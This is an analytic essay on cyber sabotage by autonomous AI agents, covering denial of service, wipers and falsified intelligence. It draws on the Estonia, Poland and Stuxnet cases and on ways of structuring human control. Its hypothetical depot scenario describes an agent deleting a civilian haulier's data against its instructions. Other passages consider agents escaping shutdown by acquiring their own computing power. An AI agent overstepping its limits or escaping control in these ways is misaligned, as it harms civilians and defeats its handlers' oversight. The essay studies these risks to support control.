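# Cyber sabotage by autonomous AI agents: escalation, proportionality and human control over the effects

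## What is cyber sabotage, and what changes when an AI agent carries it out?

Cyber sabotage uses computer operations to disrupt, destroy or mislead. A state might knock a rival's railway booking system offline (denial of service), wipe its supply command's files (data corruption), or plant nonexistent aircraft in its radar data (falsified intelligence). Espionage, state hackers' other main activity, only collects information. Both begin with an intruder inside someone else's network, and a defender who finds the intruder early often cannot tell whether the goal is sabotage or espionage.

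Until recently, people did this work themselves, using programs they had written. States can now give some or all of it to an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps and chooses those steps itself. Governments have begun to plan for this openly. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to adopt such agents for both "network defense and disruption", according to *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The handler is the person or organisation that gives an agent its task and can in principle redirect or stop it. Some handlers approve every target, while others set a goal and wait. An agent can also act outside what its handler allowed.

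### How much of state hacking is sabotage

Researchers define sabotage in different ways. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) defines it narrowly, as the intentional and irreparable destruction of information, networks or devices, and classifies the disruption of services as "protest" when the purpose is to send a political or social message. Under that definition, an outage that engineers repair the same day is not sabotage, and on a plain reading, inserting false data into a working database would not count either. A wider definition that covers both suits law and politics better, because a hospital that loses its records for six hours during a war has a grievance even if the records are restored.

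The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, maintained by a group of American researchers, is the most useful source on what share of cyber operations are sabotage. Version 2.0 covers 433 incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* classes 61 percent of them as espionage, 28 percent as simple disruption and 10.7 percent as degradation, meaning more serious damage. Sabotage in the wide sense therefore accounts for just under two in five incidents, and only about 46 incidents were degradation. The researchers also scored each incident for severity, from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death as a direct result). Few scored five or six, and none scored higher. Hedgecock, Macias and Jensen, three members of the team, conclude that people tend to exaggerate both the use and the impact of cyber operations.

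The true share of espionage is probably higher than the count shows, because the team worked from open sources and successful spying leaves nothing to report, whereas an outage has victims who notice it. Some sabotage can also be missed, since slow data corruption can pass for a fault and never reach a dataset. The team left out criminals and independent groups, and its count stops before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before AI agents could do much of this work. The count is best read as a baseline for what people did by hand.

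### The stages of an operation, and where the experts go

Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, divides a cyberattack into seven steps, and many analysts follow its scheme. Four plainer stages are enough here.

To gain access, the attackers first study the target organisation, look for a flaw in its software or an employee they can deceive, and prepare whatever they need to get in. This is slow and tends to take up most of a long campaign. The first machine they reach is seldom their target, so they then work across the network towards it, learning the layout and collecting permissions as they go. Once there, they cause the effect by shutting the system down, wiping it or altering its data. Finally, they withdraw. They break contact, remove their traces and decide whether to leave a way back in. Lockheed Martin's scheme ends with the intruder's action on the objective and leaves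 out withdrawal. That omission matters for sabotage because somebody has to decide that the damage is enough.

Spies may spend months moving quietly around a network, and so may saboteurs waiting for a crisis. An intrusion recorded as espionage may therefore be preparation for sabotage.

Every stage up to the effect has called for people who are hard to find. Gaining access takes specialists who can discover flaws and build tools around them. Moving takes operators who can read an unfamiliar network and improvise when something fails. Causing an effect that matters takes somebody who understands what the target system is for, say how a fuel depot schedules its deliveries, and when an outage would hurt. (Wiping every file in reach takes much less of that understanding, which is one reason why crude sabotage is more common than subtle sabotage.)

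Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, treats this shortage of people as the main reason why cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects. His other two reasons are that attackers have struggled with complex classification rules and with predicting what their operations would do. He argues that AI agents will mainly ease the shortage of experts. Just Security makes a similar case and illustrates it with Russia's war in Ukraine, where, according to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Russian cyber operations became much cruder within weeks of the invasion. The example only partly fits, because Bateman attributes the change to the initial technical resources running out, and a stock of prepared tools and break-ins can run out however many operators a state employs.

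*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, mid-2025) identified specialised AI tools that could complete each of Lockheed Martin's seven steps with little or no human help, except the last, acting on the objective. AI systems had done well in hacking competitions for years, but competition problems are clearer and narrower than those in a real network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* reports a later test of 18 models in which one could carry out the whole sequence and several others completed a good part of it. Booz Allen is a consultancy that urges the United States to master such agents for attack as well as defence, so its figures should be checked against a second source.

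Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, find that the AI capabilities of April 2026 have made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special training. An earlier experiment by their institution had found no statistically significant benefit when people attempted offensive tasks with AI help, and the participants almost never solved the harder challenges. The shortage of experts therefore seems to be easing. There is no comparable evidence that attackers have become better at predicting effects. If Sulmeyer is right about the constraints, states may be able to carry out many more operations without being much better at predicting what each one will do.

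### A program that runs and an agent that chooses

Programs have long been autonomous in a loose sense. Once released, a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without human control, and the Morris worm spread this way to thousands of computers in 1988. But its programmer had written every instruction before releasing it. A fixed program can contain branches, such as continuing if a machine runs a certain software version and stopping otherwise, but the programmer has to think of each one beforehand. When the program encounters something its programmer did not foresee, it either fails or carries on regardless.

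An agent works in a loop. It takes a step towards its goal, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. Suppose a handler wants to halt deliveries from a military depot. A fixed program would wipe one particular database, and if the depot's staff had moved their records the week before, it would destroy nothing useful. An agent would find the database empty and look for the records. It might discover that a civilian freight company now hosts them, and it would then have to decide whether its goal extends to that company's servers, because nobody had specified this in advance.

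Using an AI agent changes what a commander or lawyer can check before launch. They can have a fixed program read line by line and tested on a replica of the target. An agent chooses its steps during the operation and adapts to obstacles, which makes its path hard to bound. Reviewers can only judge its goal, its limits and its behaviour in earlier tests.

Attackers also struggled to predict the effects of their operations when people ran them with ordinary programs. An agent that reads its surroundings could in principle notice that it has reached a hospital and stop, whereas a fixed program will stop only if its author included that check. Whether agents do this reliably has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from the definition of an agent.

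Dubber and Lazar also contrast software with physical weapons. An autonomous vehicle or aircraft that escapes control will run out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts, so they compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident. Software needs none of these supplies and can copy itself. The contrast is fair, but it leaves out that an AI model has to run on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can switch it off. An agent escapes this limit only if it can obtain computing power for itself, along with the money or stolen access to keep it.

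### The HACCA threshold

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls an agent at that level a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. The term covers a system able to run a whole cyber campaign without human supervision. The agent must be both autonomous and capable, so the term excludes an agent that does expert work but waits for a person to approve each step, as well as one that runs unattended but achieves only what a hobbyist could.

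For its test of strength, the institute used a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, drew up in 2024 to help AI companies judge who might be able to steal their models. The scale sorts operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which are summarised below.

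| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
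| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many of the leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

A HACCA has to reach at least OC3. Just Security describes a slightly higher threshold, the work of "roughly tens of experienced hackers" over several months with at least a million dollars. Its example is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence took the security-clearance files of millions of people, but that was espionage rather than sabotage. The scale measures the resources behind an operation, not the harm it does, and a cheap operation against a fragile water utility could hurt more people than an expensive one against a well-guarded ministry.

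RAND concedes that a single scale simplifies a lot, since it combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access into one number. This matters most at the top of the scale, where OC4 and OC5 operations draw on legal cover, the interception of communications and, at OC5, access that a state has built up over decades. An agent can replace much of the labour, but it does not bring these other resources with it. A state that runs an agent can supply them, but an agent that has escaped its handler would have to operate without them.

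Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. The institute's researchers wrote in 2026 that HACCAs could become technically feasible before the end of the decade, though they acknowledged that projections from current trends have obvious limits. HACCAs could arrive earlier or later than projected. The researchers also cite tests by the security firm Irregular in which leading models scored close to zero on expert-level challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60 percent by late autumn.

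### Control, escalation and proportionality

An operator loses control of an agent when they can no longer direct, change or shut it down. Just Security lists three ways this could happen: flaws in the design let the agent drift from its objective, an adversary subverts it, or several agents interact in a way nobody anticipated. An operator loses control over the effects when the damage goes beyond what they intended or can stop, whether or not they still control the agent.

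In the case of the depot, suppose the agent wipes the freight company's servers and stops as soon as its handler tells it to. The company also carried medicines, so pharmacies in three cities run short for two weeks, even though the agent obeyed its handler throughout. Suppose a second agent ignores every order to stop but sits inside a sealed test network. Its handler has lost control of it, but it has so far harmed nobody. A reliable off switch would stop the second agent, but it would not prevent the shortages caused by the first.

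Damage of this kind can cause escalation, an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope. Escalation is deliberate when a government intends it, as when it shuts down a rival's main port to raise the pressure during a border clash. It is inadvertent when an intended act crosses a line that the actor did not recognize. For example, a state might disable what it takes for an ordinary military communications link and find that the rival also relied on it for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems a state uses to warn of nuclear attack and order nuclear use. Escalation is accidental when the act itself was unintended, as when an agent sent against a depot goes on to disable a power station. These categories depend on the attacker's intent, which the victim has to infer from the damage.

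Cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation. Just Security attributes this partly to human operators' careful calibration and to states' ability to pause, redirect or abort an operation under way. These checks may be weaker when an agent works faster than its handler can follow, even if the agent never disobeys.

The law of war's rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Governments use the word in a different sense when they call their response to an attack proportionate. They compare the response with the injury that provoked it, or with what it takes to end the attack. A response can be proportionate in this second sense and still break the law-of-war rule, for example if it matches the original attack in scale but includes a strike on a power station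 whose expected harm to civilians far outweighs the military advantage.

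## How do denial of service, data corruption and falsified intelligence do their damage?

A government has to work out what happened before it can choose a response to sabotage, and the three forms differ a good deal in how easy they are to detect. Victims notice an outage within minutes and wiped disks almost as fast, but a quietly altered record can go unnoticed in a database for years. Planted intelligence works only as long as nobody recognises it as false.

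### Denial of service

In the most common form of denial of service, an attacker infects many computers and has them all send requests to one website at once, until the site can no longer answer its real users. The hostile requests are hard to block because they look much like ordinary ones. An attacker already inside a network can instead switch a machine off or lock its owners out. Either way the data usually survives, so the service comes back once the traffic stops or somebody restarts the machine.

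Estonia suffered denial-of-service attacks on a national scale in 2007. In late April, its government began moving a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, amid riots, and three weeks of attacks on Estonian websites followed. *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study by the NATO-accredited research centre StratCom COE, describes two waves. Loosely organised attackers first targeted the president, parliament, police and news outlets. A more skilled wave began on 4 May, also hit the banks, and peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany. The traffic came from perhaps one to two million hijacked computers in 175 jurisdictions and stopped abruptly on 19 May. *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*, a summary by CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists almost every ministry, two major banks and three of the six big news organisations among the targets.

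Estonia briefly blocked all web traffic from abroad to cope with the denial of service attacks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Estonian denial of service incident*. This kept services running for people inside the country but shut out everyone else, so Estonia caused part of its own isolation. The attacks did little lasting damage. Ten years later, *Head of CERT-EE*, from Estonia's information systems authority (RIA), described them as technically simple but exceptional in scale and coordination.

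The timing of the attacks made the motive plain, but the sponsor was harder to identify. Estonia's foreign minister said on 1 May that some of the attacks came from computers in Russian government agencies, but NATO StratCom COE points out that someone else had most likely hijacked those machines too. President Toomas Hendrik Ilves was struck that attacks ended at exactly midnight, and Estonia's response team told him that this was how long somebody had paid for that day. Russia denied involvement and refused to help the investigation. Estonia indicted one hacker. Ottis (2008) deliberately named no culprit in a detailed study of the episode, *Analysis of the 2007 Cyber Attacks against Estonia*.

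Such floods disrupt a prepared country much less. After a later wave against Estonian state websites, ERR News' *RIA* reported a negligible impact. The head of the response team thought the hackers, who advertised their work on Telegram during the attacks, mainly wanted to gain notoriety and spread fear.

Intruders can deny service without flooding a system with traffic, as they did in Poland in 2025. At about seven in the morning on 29 December, a steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down at a plant that supplies heat to some 50,000 people. Intruders had stopped the industrial controllers that ran the equipment and set passwords on them so that staff could not restart them, according to the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026 by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. At around 7:30, while the intruders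 were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and loading backup copies of their programs. The outage was short and no customer lost heat or power.

A victim will always notice an outage but may take it for an accident. Nobody at the Polish heat plant suspected sabotage. Maintenance was under way, so they blamed a contractor's engineers and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew that other energy sites had been attacked the same day, and it needed more than three months to confirm its suspicion. Resetting the controllers had restored the plant quickly but erased their logs, and the intruders had destroyed most of the other evidence. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router happened to keep its event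 history after a reset.

Denial of service mostly hurts the people who depend on the target. If the target is a shared provider, it can hurt many people far away, as it did when hackers attacked Viasat's satellite network in 2022.

The attackers in Estonia changed their methods by hand as the defenders countered them. An AI agent could make such changes around the clock against hundreds of targets and time an outage to do the most harm. Keeping a service down is harder. The length of the outage at the Polish plant depended on how quickly the staff turned to their backups, and an agent that stayed to undo their repairs would risk detection. Agents can also miss things, as the intruders at the Polish plant did when they failed to connect to some of its motor drives, most likely because they had not studied the network thoroughly enough.

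### Data corruption

#### Deletion

A wiper is a program that destroys files or whole disks. Criminals who encrypt data usually offer to restore it for a payment, but an attacker who uses a wiper makes no such offer. The machines stop working, and the victim knows within minutes or hours.

The attack on the smaller heat plant was part of a wider operation that day, which mostly aimed to destroy equipment settings and data. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the official account from January 2026, covers three groups of victims. At 30 or more wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged control equipment so badly that grid operators lost contact with the sites. The farms kept generating power, and although the attackers could have interrupted that too, even losing all the farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

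At a large plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, intruders had been inside the network on and off since the spring, stealing passwords and studying the industrial systems. On 29 December, attackers launched a wiper across the network, though investigators could not fully confirm that they were the same intruders. Security software detected changes to decoy files and halted the overwriting on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly modified version the same day, but it also failed. They then targeted the servers directly, and investigators found traces of permanent destruction on the disks of at least one.

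The third victim was a manufacturer with no link to the others, apparently hit because it was easy to reach. A language model had probably written most of the wiper used in this attack. CERT Polska found nonsensical comments in the code that a human programmer would hardly have written. The wiper overwrote only part of each file, presumably to save time, but so inefficiently that overwriting everything would have been quicker. It still made the files unrecoverable. The code also had no distinctive features, so investigators could not use it to identify its author, though the attackers may not have intended this.

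The attackers used AI as a programmer's assistant. The published account gives no sign that an agent chose targets, and one detail suggests that none did. At the wind and solar farms, at least part of the destruction ran automatically through the devices in numerical order and stopped when it failed on one, as a fixed program would. An agent would probably have skipped that device and continued, destroying more equipment.

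Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in mid-January that 500,000 people would have lost electricity if the attacks had succeeded, according to Insurance Journal's *Polish Premier Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Energy Facilties* (2026). In the technical account, a figure of about that size refers to the customers who get heat from the large plant, and the grid was never at risk. Losing heat in a snowstorm would still have been serious. But a government deciding on its response in the first weeks may be relying on a description of the harm that engineers later correct.

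Wiping leaves much less doubt about intent than an outage does, because spies want to keep their access and an accident would not be followed by another attempt with modified malware. CERT Polska compared the attacks to arson. Identifying the attackers again took longer. CERT Polska traced the infrastructure behind the attack to a group that others had linked to the FSB, Russia's security service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to a different group, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed the FSB's Center 16, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. The group CERT Polska named had long shown an interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive attack before, so its earlier intrusions would have looked like espionage.

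A wiper's victim can recover only the data it backed up somewhere the attacker could not reach. How far the damage spreads depends on the wiper's design. The Polish wipers ran only where the attackers sent them, though the one at the heat plant had no channel for calling it off. NotPetya, a 2017 wiper that copied itself from network to network, spread much further than its makers could have wanted.

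#### Quiet alteration

An attacker can also alter the contents of some files without deleting any. The system keeps running, but people make decisions based on the false figures, and once they discover the tampering, they lose trust in the accurate figures too.

Suppose a military supply command keeps 20,000 stock records and an intruder alters 200 of them. An auditor who compares 50 random records with the shelves has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one altered record. Checking 300 raises that to about 95 percent. But one wrong figure is weak evidence of tampering, because every warehouse has a few, and the auditor is likely to put it down to a clerical mistake. Once the command realises that someone has tampered with the database, it has to treat all 20,000 records as doubtful, although 19,800 of them are unaltered.

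Backups help less after data is corrupted than after it is wiped. Every copy made since the intrusion contains the false figures, so the command needs an earlier one, and it may not know when the intrusion happened. A copy that is old enough will also lack months of genuine changes. Meanwhile the errors spread, because other departments order, ship and plan from the same records. By the time the command corrects the database, a convoy may already have left with the wrong ammunition.

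An agent could read thousands of records, learn what a normal entry looks like and write false ones that fit, which is tedious work for a person. It could also make simple deletion more effective by getting around obstacles and preparing many networks so that their data is deleted at the same time. Predicting which change will matter is harder. A wrong blood type in a hospital file could kill the patient or go unread until their next visit, and an agent with access only to the file could not tell which. It would also struggle with records kept on paper or offline.

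### Falsified intelligence

A victim who discovers tampering stops trusting the data. Falsified intelligence depends on that trust, because the attacker wants the victim to act on the false data or to see no need to act.

#### Stuxnet

The most thorough example is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

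Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, cylinders with fast-spinning rotors that separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the centrifuges' valves and set their speeds. The plant kept these computers off the internet, so someone had to carry Stuxnet in on a device such as a USB stick. It then searched for one particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and did nothing to machines that lacked it.

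An early version of Stuxnet, in circulation by 2007, closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. A later version, from 2009, briefly drove the rotors above their safe speed, let them run normally for weeks, and then slowed them almost to a stop. Both attacks wore out or broke the centrifuges at a rate that could be mistaken for ordinary equipment failure.

Stuxnet's sabotage needed both commands that strained the equipment and false readings that kept operators from shutting it down. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems engineer who analyzed the code, found that the early version recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings and played them back in a loop during the attack. The later version also kept the usual speeds on the operators' screens.

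The Iranians replaced the broken centrifuges and suspected faulty parts and poor workmanship, which was reasonable because that model often broke anyway. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2012 that they eventually distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. A Belarusian security company found the malware in June 2010. By then it had spread to about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but had physically damaged almost none of the equipment connected to them. Outside analysts, working from inspectors' counts, estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of its several thousand centrifuges. The enrichment programme was delayed but continued.

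Stuxnet was a fixed program. Its makers knew the plant's layout in detail and reportedly tested the attack on real centrifuges, so they could set almost all of the program's behavior in advance.

#### Sensors, databases and reports

False data can enter at several points between an event and the person who has to decide about it. At the sensor, an adversary can set out decoys or transmit false signals without breaking into any system, or can tamper with the readings on their way to the screen, as at Natanz. The defence against both is a second, independent observation. In a database, a single false entry about where a unit is stationed affects every map and plan that uses it. An adversary can also forge a message or an assessment for a human reader, who can ask where it came from.

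Errors tend to multiply as reports move up the chain of command. Two analysts may each cite the same false entry without knowing it, and their superior then reads two reports that seem to confirm each other.

Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes generative AI as a fast-developing tool for all of this. It can imitate voices and documents to fool people, and it can also produce radar, acoustic or heat signatures of things that do not exist, for other machines to take in. (The law of war permits some deceptions and forbids others, which is a matter for the section on proportionality.)

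#### Does AI favour the deceiver?

Many military planners have expected more sensors and better computers to lift the "fog of war", the uncertainty in which commanders act. Some analysts fear that AI will make it possible to find mobile missile launchers and submarines, and so to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, disputes this in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) reviews his argument at length and finds that it rests on two independent reasons.

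Sensors fail and enemies lie, so anyone who combines data needs a theory of which data to discount, and that theory has to come from outside the data. Collecting more data does not help, because the new data could be wrong for the same reasons.

The other reason, from theoretical computer science, is that many different situations on the ground could explain the same readings, and the work of finding the right one grows faster than the supply of computing power. For example, if two radars each report ten blips, a computer has to decide which blip on one matches which on the other. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair them, but a known shortcut quickly finds the best. With a third radar, there are about 13 trillion combinations, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

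Lin admires the book but sees limits to this second argument. It holds for the worst case, which commanders may seldom face. A computer can also find a nearly optimal answer with much less computation, provided that its designers made sound assumptions about the problem. Lin gives more weight to Geist's simpler point that a state will respond if its missiles become easier to find. The state knows its own forces better than any enemy does, and it can use AI to test decoys and countermeasures before the enemy sees them.

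Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, had already based their case on the advantage of the side that hides, which can model its own forces completely and design false signatures to match, while the side that searches has to learn from noisy and possibly faked data. They imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would make an enemy's sensor data useless. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* draws a hopeful conclusion from Geist's work, that nuclear deterrence can hold if neither side can find the other's weapons. But Geist and Blumenthal also expected a "more jittery world", in which states could no longer judge the balance between attack and defence and would distrust even honest attempts at openness.

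Geist's argument seems strong for a state that conceals its own forces, because that state knows the truth about what the enemy is looking for. The argument applies only partly to an agent that breaks into an enemy's network to plant false data. An agent that adds a nonexistent squadron to the enemy's database knows that the entry is false, but it does not know what satellite images, intercepted calls or human sources the enemy will compare it with.

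An agent could quickly write a set of false records that agree with one another, in the right format and with plausible dates, and revise them as real events went on. It would be much worse at finding out whether anyone believed them. A failed deception can hurt the attacker more than a successful one would have helped. Geist and Blumenthal warn that a plan the enemy sees through is worse than useless. A victim that finds one planted report will also ask what else the intruder has touched.

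### From lost data to broken machinery

The researchers who coined the term HACCA sort damaging attacks into four types, ordered by increasing difficulty and potential damage.

- A "digital blitz" wipes data across many organisations at once. Earlier attacks of this sort relied on rare flaws in very widely used software. An agent could instead break into the organisations one by one, by lesser routes, and wait until it was ready to strike them together.
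- A "sectoral collapse" takes apart a whole branch of the economy, such as finance, after long preparation. It combines wiping with the quiet alteration of records.
- A disruptive attack on physical operations interrupts a process without breaking it, as at the smaller Polish heat plant.
- A destructive attack on physical operations breaks equipment or injures people, as Stuxnet did to centrifuges.

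This list covers damage to systems and economies, so it doesn't include deceiving a government about its enemy's forces. The harm from such a deception depends on what the government does next.

Destruction is much harder to cause than disruption, because many industrial plants have safeguards that no computer controls. A pressure relief valve is opened by the pressure itself, so an intruder who commands every controller in the plant still cannot keep it shut. Engineers also review their plants for ways a dangerous state could arise, and good practice is to guard against each one with at least one safeguard of this kind. In such a plant, even a perfect attacker may have no way to cause an explosion.

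Finding a way to cause physical damage, where one exists, usually takes physical experiments. The makers of Stuxnet had centrifuges they could break in tests. The attackers who planted the Triton malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant got into its safety controllers, but they twice triggered safe shutdowns by mistake, and the plant's engineers found them. An agent can practise on a computer model of a plant, but it will discover the model's errors only at the target, and it needs human help to buy a turbine and wreck it in a test. It also can't cross by itself into a network with no outside connection, although only 16 percent of organisations in one survey had isolated their industrial systems in this way.

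These protections have gaps. A ship or an aircraft often cannot fail safely by stopping, as a factory can. In 2024 a cargo ship lost power off Baltimore, without any sabotage, and brought down a bridge that will cost four to five billion dollars to replace. Even temporary disruption can last for weeks when specialists have to reprogram damaged controllers one at a time. A state at war also has other ways to cause physical damage. Cheap drones have done far more harm to Ukraine's power grid than Russian hackers have, so Russia has little reason to spend years on a cyberattack that might blow up a transformer. If agents make sabotage more common, most of the increase will probably be in wiped data and interrupted services.

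The table compares the three forms, with data corruption split in two because deletion and quiet alteration behave so differently.

| | Denial of service | Data corruption: deletion | Data corruption: quiet alteration | Falsified intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does to the victim | Makes a system unavailable by flooding it, stopping it or locking its owners out | Destroys files, disks or the software in equipment | Changes some records and leaves the system running | Plants false readings, entries or reports for the victim to act on |
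| How soon the victim notices | Within minutes, though it may suspect a fault | Within minutes or hours | After weeks or years, if ever | Often only after acting on it; at Natanz, after years |
| Whether the victim can reverse it | Usually, within hours or days | Only from backups out of the attacker's reach | With difficulty, since backups contain the errors and all records become doubtful | It can correct the data but not the decisions it has made |
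| How far it tends to spread | To those who depend on the service; further if the provider is shared | As far as the attacker sends it, or much further if the program copies itself | To everyone who uses the records | Into every map, plan or report that draws on the false data |
| What the victim is likely to infer about intent | Protest, pressure or an accident | Deliberate destruction | Clerical error at first, hostile planning after discovery | Nothing at first; after discovery, careful hostile planning and perhaps more false data elsewhere |

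## Who makes the decisions, the handler or the agent?

A sabotage operation involves several decisions, and a handler can make some of them and leave the rest to the agent. Asking who makes each decision therefore shows who controls the operation better than asking whether the whole operation is autonomous.

### Six decisions

Suppose an army plans to cross a river on Thursday morning and wants the enemy's ammunition to arrive late. An enemy supply depot sends out about 120 lorries a day, and the drivers check a scheduling database to find out what to load and where to take it. The handler sends an AI agent to disable the database.

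Somebody first has to set the goal, which here is to delay ammunition for two days. The target is the system the agent will damage. The scheduling database is the obvious choice, but the fuel pumps or the loading-bay computers might also work. The route is the networks the agent passes through to reach the target, some of which may belong to civilians. The effect is what the agent does there, which could be locking the staff out, deleting the schedule or quietly altering it. Timing matters because staff who lose the schedule on Monday will have a paper system running by Thursday. Somebody also has to decide when to stop, including whether to strike again if the staff restore the database.

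The table shows who makes each decision in three cases. In handler-directed action, a human chooses or approves the target and the effect before the agent acts. In delegated self-direction, the handler sets a goal and limits, and the agent chooses targets, means or timing within those limits. In unauthorised self-direction, the agent acts outside what its handler asked for or allowed.

| Decision | Handler-directed action | Delegated self-direction | Unauthorised self-direction |
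|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Handler | Handler | Handler sets it, but the agent may stretch or replace it |
| Target | Handler chooses or approves it | Agent, within the handler's limits | Agent, perhaps one that the handler ruled out |
| Route | Often the agent, unless the handler approves each network | Agent, within any limits on whose networks it may enter | Agent, perhaps through forbidden networks |
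| Effect | Handler chooses or approves it | Agent, from a permitted range | Agent, perhaps more severe than the handler allowed |
| Timing | Usually the handler | Agent, within a set period | Agent, perhaps outside that period |
| When to stop | Handler, while the connection lasts | Agent, on conditions set beforehand; also the handler, if it can reach the agent | Agent, perhaps after an order to stop |

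### The depot in three versions

In the handler-directed version, the agent gets into the depot's network on Monday and reports that the scheduling database shares a server with a list of medical supplies. The handler consults a logistics officer and a lawyer, then authorises the agent only to lock the staff out of the schedule at eight on Wednesday evening, leaving the medical list alone. The agent does so at that time. On Friday evening the handler tells it to unlock the database and leave. Even here the agent made one decision by itself, which was to enter through the network of a civilian haulier that exchanges delivery notes with the depot. The handler never asked what route it had taken.

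In the delegated version, the handler writes instructions on Monday and expects to read about the result on Thursday. The agent is to delay ammunition for 48 hours from Wednesday evening, preferably by disabling the schedule. It may damage only army computers, and it may not delete anything. Once inside, it finds that the staff print the next day's schedule every afternoon, so locking the schedule database would have no effect until Friday. It locks the loading-bay computers instead. This serves the goal better than the handler's idea and stays within the limits. But the loading bays also release bandages for field hospitals. The handler would have wanted to know that, but finds out a day later.

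In the unauthorised version, the handler gives the same instructions. This time the staff print nothing, so the agent locks the database as expected, but by midnight they are working from a copy that the haulier keeps. The agent finds the copy and deletes it, along with the delivery records of the haulier's other customers. It has damaged a civilian computer and deleted data, both against its instructions, and it did so in pursuit of the goal its handler gave it. An agent doesn't need purposes of its own to act without authorisation. (The next section covers real cases.)

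Whether an action counts as delegated or unauthorised depends on how carefully the handler wrote the instructions. If the handler had written only "make sure the depot cannot schedule deliveries", it would be hard to argue that they had forbidden the deletion. A government embarrassed by the result would still have good reason to call the deletion unauthorised. Precise instructions make that claim easier to check, whatever the law says about responsibility.

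### Approving, supervising and setting limits

A human can control a decision by approving each act beforehand, by supervising the agent with the power to interrupt it, or by setting limits in advance and leaving it alone. Military writers often call these arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, though the last term understates the role of the person who set the limits.

The practical difference between forms of human control is what the agent does if the human does nothing. An agent that needs approval waits, while a supervised agent carries on. An agent working within preset limits also carries on, but its handler may be unable to reach it.

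The power to interrupt an agent protects best against effects that are slow or reversible, but the worst mistakes may be fast and irreversible. Suppose a supervisor needs three minutes to notice a mistake, understand it and send an order to stop. If the agent has locked the depot's staff out of the database, the delay hardly matters, because the supervisor can have it unlock the database again. If the agent deletes the whole schedule in 40 seconds, the order arrives too late.

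Limits set in advance work without a connection to the agent or anyone watching the operation, but they cover only what their writer thought of. The agent must also be able to tell whether it is obeying them. Under a limit such as "only military computers", it could not tell whether army records on a civilian company's server were a permitted target.

A handler can use a different method for each decision. For the depot, it might set limits on the route, supervise the agent's movement and insist on approving the effect. Calling this arrangement "human in the loop" would be accurate about the effect but misleading about the route, where civilians are most likely to be.

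### What pushes handlers to delegate

Officers most often cite speed as the reason for using agents. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the US Army's networks, said the Army runs and defends them at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a 2026 research agenda, likewise describes agents that change the tempo of cyber activity and so complicate oversight.

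The argument from speed is stronger for defence than for sabotage, because a defender has to respond whenever an intruder turns up, while a saboteur can usually choose when to act. The handler in the depot example has from Monday to Wednesday to approve a target and an effect. Speed matters to the saboteur mainly after the defenders notice the agent, when the agent may have only a few minutes to act before they shut it out.

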